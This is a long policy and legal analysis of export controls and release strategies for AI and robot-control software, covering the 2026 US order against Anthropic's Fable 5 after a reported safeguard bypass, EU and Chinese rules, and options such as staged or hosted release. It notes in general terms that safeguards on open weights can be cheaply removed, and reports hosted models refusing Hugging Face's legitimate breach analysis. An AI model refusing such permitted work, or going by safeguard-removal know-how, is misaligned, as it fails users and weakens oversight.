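In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted model Mythos 5 with added safeguards. A company, reportedly Amazon, then told officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) describes the dispute over how serious this was in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow method that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

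On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not reliably separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

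Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but had never issued one this broad for AI models.

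The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which allows the government to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

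Lawyers raised objections to both the reach of the order and its theory of what an export is:

- **The wrong scope.** Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the order covered nearly all foreigners, including those in allied countries. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models served.
- **No transfer.** A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never gets the weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as falling outside export control when no technology or source code changed hands.
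- **A missing power.** The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access. Congress would hardly need such a law if Commerce already had the power.

The government could argue that access to a model gradually gives away the technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some individual answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item. That theory would support controlling dangerous answers more easily than banning all foreign use. He considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face but thinks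 it far from clear that remote use is an export.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also criticized the order as policy. It argued that all software has flaws that need repair, and asked whether the government could now switch off an American laboratory's model whenever someone reported a flaw.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick allowed selected "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The whole order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Lutnick said the government had spent the period working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days, and its withdrawal left the government's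 legal theory largely untested.

### Could Commerce send such a letter to a robot laboratory?

The US Commerce Department could send a laboratory a letter restricting publication, and a university with a small legal office might comply before anyone tested whether the letter was lawful. Whether it was legally binding would depend on how the laboratory had handled the material.

Export controls apply most easily to a laboratory that keeps its weights private. The strongest objection in Anthropic's case was that users never received the model, but that objection does not apply when a laboratory sends a weight file to a partner abroad. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself". A company that sells humanoids with proprietary weights on board could therefore receive a letter with a firmer legal basis than the one Anthropic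 received.

A university that intends to publish has a much better defence. Section 744.22 applies only to items that are subject to the EAR, and unpublished results of fundamental research are not. The university should be able to prove its intention, for example with a data management plan, a submitted paper or a record of earlier releases. Its defence would be weaker if it had accepted a sponsor's veto or had already decided to hold the weights back. Commerce might still argue that its power over emerging technology under the 2018 act goes further than the current regulations.

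Commerce could also change those regulations. The exception for firearm files shows that it can keep a narrow class of downloadable material under control. Mayer Brown mentions a more general tool, the temporary category 0Y521, which BIS could use for AI models that exceed published technical limits. A similar entry for robot software would at least give laboratories advance notice of the government's concerns. But it would not cover published files unless Commerce also amended section 734.7.

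A letter would achieve much less after publication, because the published version is outside the EAR and no order can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Commerce could still try to control an unpublished successor or private technical help for a foreign user. A laboratory that expects an objection therefore has good reason to settle it before release.

### European rules

In the European Union, the same laboratory would be subject to Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the dual-use regulation, which sets a common control list. National authorities issue the licences. The list's robot entry is close to the American one, so ordinary humanoid software is usually unlisted there too. Making listed software available online to people outside the Union counts as export.

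The regulation exempts software and technology in the public domain, meaning material available without restrictions on further sharing. Copyright restrictions don't remove the exemption, so material can qualify under an ordinary open-source licence. A second exemption covers basic scientific research, but it is much narrower than the American one. The research must mainly seek new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and must not be directed primarily at a practical aim. A study of how two-legged balance works might qualify, but a controller designed to carry boxes up a staircase probably would not, even if its developers planned to publish everything.

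The research exemption also applies only to technology, not to software. A European laboratory that wants to publish listed source code would have to rely on the public domain exemption, and it is unclear whether unpublished material qualifies.

In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. He obtained one under protest. A district court supported the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving open when a scientific publication needs a licence. The case concerned a virus on the export control list, so it has little direct bearing on walking software that isn't listed, but it could matter a great deal for a program covered by an entry on drones.

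The regulation also lets national authorities require a licence for an unlisted item if it may serve a weapons of mass destruction programme, or a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The public domain and research exemptions appear as notes to the control list, so it is less certain how far they limit this power. A laboratory notified of such a requirement should stop the transfer and consult the authority.

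| | American EAR | American ITAR | EU dual-use regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Outside the rules, with exceptions for encryption and firearm files | Information in the public domain excluded | Exempt, with special treatment for encryption |
| Research | Science and engineering intended for publication, at any institution | Fundamental research at accredited American higher education institutions | Basic research without a mainly practical aim, for technology only |
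| Foreign colleague inside the territory | Can be a deemed export | Can be an export | Not normally an export, though rules on technical assistance may apply |

### American pressure on partnerships in 2026

Export law may allow a public release even when a grant forbids the collaboration that produced it. Under a 2019 defence act, the Pentagon keeps the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions. Researchers with Pentagon funding may not collaborate with these institutions or use their equipment. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the July version names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, and now includes Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Pentagon did not publish its evidence against individual institutions.

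Congress has written parts of this policy into law. AAU, an association of leading research universities, explains that the defence act for 2025 bars Pentagon funding for universities that collaborate on fundamental research with listed institutions. A university can break this rule even if the research is entirely open. The following year's act extended the limits.

The NSF plans a similar ban. It announced in a letter of 8 July, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that grant money could no longer support collaboration with organisations on several government lists, or with their employees. Senior researchers on a grant would also have to give up any position at a listed organisation and any research support from it. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a move from case-by-case approval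 to a full ban.

A university that ignored the ban could lose its NSF funding. University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* says the university received $37.3 million from the NSF in the 2026 financial year and would have to follow the policy to keep receiving such money. Universities would also have to certify compliance, and Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* says a false certification could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

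McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reported on 4 December that the NSF had since weakened the restrictions, which were still a proposal, and that research organisations feared they would discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. A House bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would go further and apply a ban to federally funded research generally.

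These rules restrict partnerships and funding, but they do not stop a laboratory from posting a file that a student at Fudan can download. They can still discourage publication, because a laboratory may drop a joint dataset or a co-author to protect its grants. They are also a clumsy way to keep open robot software from a foreign army, since the listed institution loses contact with the American researchers but can still get the code.

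### The legal check for the four items

The walking controller, item (a), easily meets the American rules for publication if the laboratory's contracts give no one a veto over publication and the laboratory posts the files without access controls. It should make sure that the simulation code contains no confidential designs from the robot's manufacturer. In Europe the laboratory should rely on the controller being unlisted, because a practical walking program is unlikely to count as basic research.

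The manipulation model, item (b), also appears to be unlisted, and the 2025 rule would not have covered it. The main legal danger arises if the laboratory shares the weights only with approved users, because it can then no longer treat them as published and must check each recipient's country, employer and intended use. Export law does not override the licence on the original weights.

Section 734.7 mentions computer-readable datasets, so the laboratory has a clear way to publish item (c) under American law. If a listed Chinese university helped to record the data, the laboratory should check its Pentagon and NSF terms before any further joint work. In Europe, privacy law may be the stricter limit, because recordings of identifiable people are personal data.

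The laboratory should get specialist advice before releasing the coordination program, item (d). It should compare the program's exact functions with the drone entries on both American lists and the European one, and ask the State Department for a decision if the swarming entry might apply. A version that only assigns destinations to walking robots in a warehouse has a good chance of falling outside the drone entries, but that is less likely if the laboratory has adapted and tested the program for drones. Military funding would add contract terms to check.

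## How China licenses exports of legged-robot software

American and European control lists leave out most ordinary humanoid software, but if the invented laboratory were in Beijing, it would face a list that explicitly includes such software. On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63, which requires export licences for some legged robots, certain robot joints, and software and know-how designed for legged robots. The requirements take effect on 29 December.

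### Exempt humanoids, controlled software

The announcement defines a legged robot as a mobile robot that moves on one or more legs. A robot that walks on feet needs a licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it weighs at least 80 kg with its battery, or 65 kg without
- it works steadily at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below
- it has radio or satellite communication
- it can reach 20 km/h, travel 15 km, jump 60 cm or climb 30 cm

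The limits for speed, range, jumping and climbing are higher for robots with wheels on their legs. A robot needs a licence if it meets any one of the conditions, so even a small robot dog needs one if it has a satellite link.

A note to this entry excludes robots with one or two legs, unless they can join together into a controlled machine. A humanoid can therefore exceed every limit in the entry and still not need a licence under it. The humanoid Tiangong Ultra, for example, ran 100 metres at more than twice the speed that would subject a four-legged robot to export controls. The entry for joints covers only those specially designed for controlled robots, with a torque above 200 newton-metres and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram, so it also excludes joints made only for humanoids.

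The software and know-how entries have no such exclusion. They cover items specially designed for "all types" of legged robots, which the announcement defines to include humanoids. A company could therefore export a finished humanoid without a licence but would need one to export the program that trains it. Stan (2026), in *China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December*, reads the entries this way. *机器人出口新规发布* (科创板日报, 2026), from the Chinese business press, describes them as covering only software and technology designed for the controlled robots, but the Chinese text does not support that reading.

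The exemption for humanoids may also be narrower than it appears, because every humanoid ships with software installed. The general notes to China's dual-use control list also control an item inside another product if it is a main component and can be removed for another use. A strict official could conclude that the operating system in a Unitree G1 needs a licence even though the robot does not. Unitree could reply that the notes exempt software that is sold at retail without restrictions and that users install themselves, but the announcement does not settle the question.

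### The software and know-how lists

The software entry has four headings.

| Heading | What a humanoid laboratory might have under it |
|---|---|
| Robot operating systems | Programs that pass messages between sensors, motors and controllers |
| Virtual simulation systems | A simulator built around the robot's digital model |
| Platforms linking the cloud, nearby computers and robots | Software that divides work between remote servers and the robots |
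| Data collection and model training systems | Teleoperation recording tools and training code |

Whether the entry covers a piece of software depends largely on the words "specially designed". The general notes apply them to items developed for a particular purpose with distinctive properties, such as equipment that is designed for a missile and has no other function or use. General middleware such as ROS also runs on wheeled robots and factory arms, so it should fall outside the entry. It is less clear whether a version rewritten for the joints and sensors of one humanoid would too.

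None of the four headings names a finished controller. Walking and handling objects appear instead in the know-how entry, which the list calls "technology". Of its ten headings, the most relevant to humanoids are:

- robot arm design and dexterous hands
- combining data from several kinds of sensor
- motion and task control
- task decisions
- positioning and navigation
- several robots working together as a group

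The other headings cover flexible joints, sensors and interaction between people and robots.

Know-how can be exported through technical help as well as documents. The general notes count training, technical guidance and consulting as ways of transferring technology, so an engineer in Beijing who privately coaches a foreign user through an installation could be exporting controlled know-how even if the code is public.

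### Exemptions for research and public material

Announcement No. 63 has one research exception, which covers motion and task control technology used for basic research. The other nine know-how headings and the software entry have no such exception. Someone who read only the announcement might therefore conclude that a basic study of robot hands needs a licence.

The general notes in the 2024 edition of the dual-use list have broader exemptions. For technology, they exempt information in the public domain, technology in basic scientific research, and knowledge needed for an ordinary patent application. They also exempt public-domain software, but they have no research exemption for software. The ministry will add the new entries to this list on 29 December, so the general exemptions should apply to them unless the ministry also changes the notes.

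That makes the special exception for motion control puzzling, because the general notes already seem to cover it. Officials may have repeated the rule where they expected the most questions, or they may have meant to deny the exemption to the other headings. In the second case, a laboratory that relied on the general notes for those headings would be taking a risk. The wording also differs slightly, since the notes exempt technology *in* basic research, while the announcement exempts technology *used for* it. A practical walking method sent to a foreign group that studies balance might qualify only under the announcement's wording. That wording would not help with a public upload, because the laboratory cannot know how each downloader will use the method.

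The notes define basic research about as narrowly as European law does. Most humanoid projects would not meet that definition, so a laboratory that wants to publish will usually have to rely on the public-domain exemption. This covers technology or software already in public use that others may continue to use without restriction. An ordinary open-source licence should be acceptable, as in Europe.

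### Whether weights are software or know-how

The general notes define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they fit this definition poorly. They fit better under technology, because the notes count "models", formulas and engineering designs as technical data. The word "models" appears alongside blueprints and diagrams, so the drafters probably meant engineering models, but the notes don't limit it to those.

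MOFCOM's earlier announcement on rare-earth technology, *商务部公告2025第62号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), explicitly included data such as process parameters and simulation data in the controlled technology. Announcement No. 63 has no matching sentence.

Whether a walking controller needs a licence could depend on whether its weights are classified as software or know-how. They match none of the four software headings, but as know-how they fall naturally under motion and task control. The training and simulation code is much easier to classify because the software entry names both kinds of system. A laboratory's code could therefore be clearly controlled while the status of its weights is doubtful.

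### Whether a public upload is an export

Article 2 of China's Export Control Law (2020) applies when a controlled item is moved from China to another country, or when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies one to a foreign organisation or individual. Controlled items include related technical documents and other data.

The article does not mention websites. Uploading a file to a foreign service looks like a transfer abroad, and posting it on a Chinese site that foreigners can reach might count as supplying it to them. The article's wording also seems to cover a foreign doctoral student who reads controlled code inside the Beijing laboratory, much as the American deemed export rule does.

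The exemption covers only what is already in the public domain, so it may not cover the first upload of a file. The laboratory could argue that the file enters the public domain as soon as it is online, which leaves nothing to license, but the file is not public before the upload, and the upload itself sends it abroad. American rules avoid this problem by treating the posting as publication, but the Chinese notes have no equivalent provision. The announcement's practical instructions do not help either, because they concern goods at a border, and uploading a file involves no customs declaration. Exporters of goods must write the control code on the declaration, and customs officers can hold a shipment if they doubt it.

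### The October draft on AI technologies

China's treatment of language models suggests how officials might treat legged-robot software. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a separate catalogue of those that China bans or restricts from export. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), places 23 of them under artificial intelligence, in the areas of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The proposal excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers.

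New open-source releases would still need a licence, but getting one would be easier. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the commerce ministry plans automatic licences for open-source exports of AI technology, so most could go ahead as soon as the developer reports them. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as exporting its technology, but using it through a website, app or programming interface would not.

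The draft therefore treats the first open release of a listed technology as an export, though an easy one to license. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad or license foreign use. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026) reports that the language-model company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange it had completed the registration it needed to open-source several recent and forthcoming models. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays a report from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, that DeepSeek had also registered and released its work. That report appeared six days after the requirement began, so registration evidently need not delay a release much.

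This outcome was milder than some had feared. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks on options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. It said the first real signal would probably come from how the major laboratories released their next models.

The October draft does not bind officials who apply Announcement No. 63. The announcement is based on the Export Control Law, while the draft is based on the Foreign Trade Law and rules on technology trade. The announcement also has no automatic licence for open-source work, so on its face a robotics laboratory has to apply for an ordinary dual-use licence, which is a much heavier requirement than registration. A laboratory with a large vision-language-action model should also check the October annex, because the model could fall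 under both regimes.

### The ministry's reasons and outside readings

In a statement carried by Xinhua on 30 November, the ministry's spokesperson said the items have obvious dual uses, including military reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The spokesperson described the controls as normal international practice, meant to protect national security and meet non-proliferation duties, and promised to approve applications that comply with the rules. China had given advance notice of the measures to governments with which it holds export control talks.

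Reconnaissance and bomb disposal are reasons to control machines, but the spokesperson did not explain why software for a humanoid should need a licence when the humanoid does not. The software's control code, 2D905, provides a small clue. The 9 stands for "other national security factors", whereas a 0 in its place would have meant conventional weapons. Under the general notes, the most important reason for a control determines this digit, so officials apparently had something broader than weapons in mind.

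The Associated Press linked the exemption for finished humanoids to their limited military potential. 科创板日报 stressed that the controls are selective and exempt light civilian products. Investors were more worried, and Unitree's shares fell by as much as 9.2%, according to Stan. Stan also quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University analyst, as saying that "robotics is no exception", which suggests that he sees the measure as part of a wider pattern of Chinese controls.

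China may also have a commercial motive. It has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to an estimate in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Allowing robot exports but requiring licenses for the know-how would help protect that lead. In July, the United States banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots, a move Beijing called protectionist. The ministry's statement did not present the November controls as a response to the ban.

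### What changes for Chinese open releases

The rules do not apply until 29 December, so earlier releases are weak evidence of their effect. Files that Chinese developers have already published under open terms, such as X-Humanoid's XR-1 or Unitree's datasets, should qualify as public-domain material. A new version would not automatically qualify, because its changes are not yet public. Developers with finished work therefore have a reason to publish it before the rules take effect.

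Unitree may be an early test case, because it left some training code and weights out of its September release of UnifoLM-WLA-1.0. If it releases any of this material after 29 December, it will have to decide whether it needs a licence. The training code would come close to the fourth software heading, and Unitree had tested the model only on its own G1. X-Humanoid would have a stronger argument that a successor to XR-1 needs no licence, because XR-1 also runs on a two-armed Franka system with no legs.

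The "specially designed" test thus restricts specialised models more than general ones, even though general models are easier to misuse. Chinese developers can also lawfully reduce their exposure to the controls by building and documenting their software for wheeled robots and fixed arms as well as humanoids.

If the controls discourage publication, developers would probably release weights without training code, take longer to release files after announcing a model, or exclude foreign users through licence terms or download sites. Such changes could have other causes, because Unitree was already releasing its models in stages before China announced the controls.

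### The four items in Beijing

| Item | Closest heading | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Walking controller | Motion and task control for the weights; simulation and model training systems for the code | Whether the weights count as know-how |
| (b) Manipulation model | Motion and task control, task decisions | Whether a model that also works on robots without legs is "specially designed" for legged ones |
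| (c) Dataset | None that clearly fits | Whether recorded movements count as technical data about motion control |
| (d) Coordination program | Group operation of several robots; possibly platforms linking the cloud and robots | Whether source code can fall under a know-how heading, and whether the program is specific to legged robots |

The walking controller is the item most likely to need a licence, because it is useful only on legged robots and its simulation and training code match two software headings. The laboratory could more confidently publish a paper on the principles of balance than the package itself, although a paper that details a practical control method also conveys know-how.

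The dataset is the least likely to need an export license, because the fourth software heading covers systems that collect data, and the recordings are only the output of such a system. If the laboratory released its teleoperation software with the recordings, it would need to check that software separately.

There is a good argument that the coordination program falls outside these controls, because it is not specific to legged robots. That also makes it the easiest of the four items to misuse, and the laboratory would have to check it against China's drone controls before relying on this argument. For the other three items, the prudent course after 29 December is to ask the ministry for a written answer before uploading anything not already public.

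## Choosing between full release, limited access and withholding

Export law usually leaves the laboratory free to choose how to release an item. Righetti and Boulanin describe openness as a continuum, and a laboratory can choose a different degree of openness for each file. The table compares eight forms of release.

| Form | What science keeps | Misuse it hinders | Cost to the laboratory | How it fails |
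|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything, including tests on other robots | None directly | Documentation and support | Nobody can recall the files |
| Paper with details removed | The idea and the results, but no exact repeat | Copying by people with little expertise | Judging what to cut | Experts work out the missing details |
| Code without weights | The method, for groups that can afford the training | Use by people without data or computing power | Little | Someone else trains the model and shares the weights |
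| Model with reduced abilities | Tests of the remaining abilities | Uses that need the missing ability | Extra training and testing | Users restore the ability, or the cut removes useful skills too |
| Staged release | Everything, but later | Misuse during the delay | Monitoring between stages | An equivalent appears elsewhere during the delay |
| Controlled access | Independent work by approved groups | Anonymous and casual misuse | Identity checks, agreements and export checks | A recipient leaks the file |
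| Hosted use | Independent scores, but little adaptation | Misuse that shows up in users' requests | Servers and staff for as long as people need the model | Network delay, false accounts, refusal of honest users |
| Withholding | A claim that outsiders cannot check | All misuse, while the file stays secret | Lost recognition and secure storage | Theft or independent discovery |

### Publishing part of the work

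A paper can describe a method but omit the details that would most help a malicious reader. Righetti and Boulanin give the example of a paper on the dual-use risk of AI in drug discovery that did this. For a walking controller, the omitted details might be the scoring rule used in training or the settings that allow a network trained in simulation to work on a real robot. A good robotics team would probably work these out, though a small group might never do so.

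Unitree's robot dogs show how much skilled engineers can learn from a detailed academic document. In 2019, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot based partly on research funded by the American military. A few months earlier, Ben Katz, one of its developers, had published a master's thesis describing its actuators, the units that drive the joints. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that within six months Katz had found Chinese companies selling copies. Katz also said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost to the millimetre.

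Leaving the actuator details out of the thesis might have delayed those copies, but it would also have hurt research. Katz thinks robotics has advanced a lot because such actuators became available, and none of the American researchers Reuters interviewed wanted the work kept secret. The thesis also wasn't enough for mass production. Joao Ramos, who worked in the same laboratory, credited Unitree with the engineering that made it possible.

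Publishing code without weights gives a similar kind of protection, which is stronger when the model is harder to retrain. It is weak for a walking controller, which others can retrain in simulation. It is stronger for a manipulation model, because training one also takes many hours of recordings. A program with no trained network, such as the coordination program, has no weights to withhold.

### Safeguards and missing abilities

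Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or add a separate program that checks instructions. Skilled users can remove such safeguards from downloaded weights. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, describes the removal as quick and cheap in its 2025 overview, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. The overview covers general-purpose models, but robot weights are just as easy to alter in private.

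Teaching a model an ability it never learned is harder than restoring one it was trained to hide. Researchers from the Institute, the non-profit group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford removed harmful material from a language model's training data. The filtered model resisted later tampering more than ten times as well as models given defences after training, with little loss of performance. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering seems to work best when developers remove whole fields of knowledge, but it is unclear how well it works when a harmful ability is closely tied to a useful one.

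In robotics, military and civilian uses nearly always require the same skills. If a developer left every recording of a robot lifting a box out of the training data, the resulting model would be no good at carrying ammunition or at warehouse work. Filtering could still remove narrow skills with little civilian use, if the recordings contain any.

A robot model's built-in refusals also have less information to rely on, because the model outputs movements, which do not reveal their purpose. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's information sheet for a model that runs on the robot's own computer, recommends pairing the model with a separate reasoning model that judges whether an instruction is safe, and with controllers that prevent collisions and keep the robot balanced. Someone who ran such a model from downloaded files could leave out the reasoning model.

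Removable safeguards still have some value, because many people lack the skill or patience to remove them. Commey treats them as worthwhile when the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. In an illustrative baseline, Commey assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and make defenders' use of the model 13% less productive. On a humanoid, a default speed limit also protects people near an inexperienced user, even though an army would remove it.

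Because safeguards are easy to remove, the laboratory should have an outside auditor examine the weights before release. The UK AI Security Institute counts such full-access audits, along with filtering the training data, among the most important measures for open weights. The auditor can alter the model to measure the worst that a capable user could get from it, which is impossible by only sending it inputs. Few developers report such tests, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found tests from before release for only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

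### Staged release and a head start for defenders

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known precedent for releasing a model in stages. OpenAI announced the text generator in February and published only the smallest version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI then reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped people prepare, or OpenAI may have overestimated the danger. Two students also built and published their own version before the full release, which makes the effect of the delay even harder to judge.

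A release stage is useful only if the developer learns something from it that could change the next one. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it opened hosted access immediately and published the weights eleven days later. Eleven days is enough to find crashes and obvious faults, but probably not to discover how people might misuse the model. Before the first stage, a developer should decide what it will look for and which findings would make it stop.

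A developer can also use the delay to give selected defenders the model first. Commey calculates the chance that they are ready before adversaries have found a substitute and before the public release. Defenders put their protection in place at a rate of μ a year, so they take 1/μ years on average. Adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years. The density of defenders finishing at time t is μ·exp(−μt), and the probability that adversaries still have nothing by then is exp(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives:

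P = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline λ of 0.95. The last two columns divide up the cases in which the defenders are too late.

| Defenders' average time to prepare | Head start | Defenders ready in time | Adversaries find a substitute first | Public release comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 6 months | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 1 year | 64% | 31% | 5% |
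| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 6 months | 18% | 34% | 48% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 1 year | 26% | 50% | 23% |

For slow defenders, doubling the head start raises the chance of success only from 18% to 26%. Even an unlimited head start would raise it to just 34%, because the adversaries keep searching. Faster preparation helps much more, so Commey advises tying early access to completed work, such as tested repairs, rather than to a calendar date. When adversaries are quick, a head start may be of little use. With λ at 4 and μ at 0.5, a full year gives defenders about an 11% chance of success.

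The formula describes one typical group of defenders and leaves out the risk that a recipient leaks the model. It also assumes that defenders have defensive measures to put in place. In cybersecurity they do, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. The Institute measured that lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

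Defenders could put almost no protections in place against a walking controller, so early access to it would achieve much less. The coordination program is a better candidate because teams that defend sites against drones could test their detection and jamming equipment against it. But if the tests showed that they needed new equipment, buying and installing it might well take closer to two years than six months.

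### Approved users, hosted models and withholding

Google's Gemini Robotics models are a current example of restricted release. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced three models on 30 July. Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid, On-Device 2 runs without a network connection, and ER 2 plans long tasks and directs several robots as a team. Google made ER 2 available to developers as a hosted service but limited the two models that produce movements to early-access partners. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports more than 100 trusted testers. Google may have set these limits as much to test a new product as to protect security.

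The arrangement lets approved groups try the models on their own robots, but everyone else has to trust Google's figures. For example, researchers outside the programme cannot repeat the test in which Google DeepMind reports a 75.6% success rate for On-Device 2 on the Dexmate, a robot new to the model, compared with 33.3% for the previous version.

Identity checks work better when the supplier controls every delivery. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, check who is ordering DNA and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. A customer who wants a different sequence has to order again and go through another check. A robotics laboratory that shares weights checks the recipient only once, then depends on the recipient's honesty and computer security. One leak has the same effect as a public release. The laboratory must also do export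 checks that a public release might have avoided.

Technical locks could reduce the danger of leaks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes hardware locking, which ties a model to a specific secure device. This might suit a robot with a built-in computer better than a language model that people expect to run anywhere. But the special hardware burdens small developers, and the method would help only in niche cases. Developers could also keep part of the model on their own server, but exchanging data with the server adds delay, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

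Hosted use suits planning programs better than balance controllers, which cannot tolerate the delay of a distant server. The operator's filters can also block legitimate users. Commey reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in on its own systems in July 2026, commercial hosted models refused because the material contained real attack code, so its team finished the work with a downloaded model. A bomb-disposal unit that depended on a hosted robot model could face a similar refusal or lose its connection during an emergency.

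Withholding code or weights protects best against people who could not develop them themselves. Righetti and Boulanin consider withholding, or pausing the work, when massive misuse and severe harm are possible. The laboratory still has to guard what it withholds, and other researchers cannot check its claims unless it admits an auditor. It should also set a date to reconsider the decision, because a comparable public release would remove much of the reason for secrecy.

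### Weapons bans and the 2022 pledge

A laboratory can attach a ban on weapons use to most of these forms of release. The ban gives it grounds to act against a company or university that breaks the terms, but an armed group will ignore it. The ban also means that the licence is not open source, because an open-source licence cannot forbid particular uses.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter that is the robotics industry's best-known promise of this kind. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reproduces it. The companies promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support others who did so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore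 technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter does not provide for inspections or penalties.

Most of the reporting on compliance concerns Unitree. The difficulty of tracing its robots was already clear earlier in 2022, when Russian media showed a Go1 robot dog with a rocket launcher on its back. As the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* recounts, the company said it could not trace the machine and blamed resellers. Armed Unitree robots continued to appear after the pledge:

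- In autumn 2023 US Marines fitted a rocket launcher to a Go1 and fired it remotely.
- In May 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's B1 robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, writes that they carried assault rifles.
- In April 2025 a Chinese military video showed a Go2 firing an automatic rifle, with the company's logo visible.
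- In July 2025 a college in Chongqing held a military training exercise with two armed Unitree robots.

Unitree replied in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. It has also said it does not sell to China's military. The investigative firm Kharon found it unclear how the army had obtained the robots. None of these cases shows that Unitree itself armed a robot, so they do not prove that it broke the central promise.

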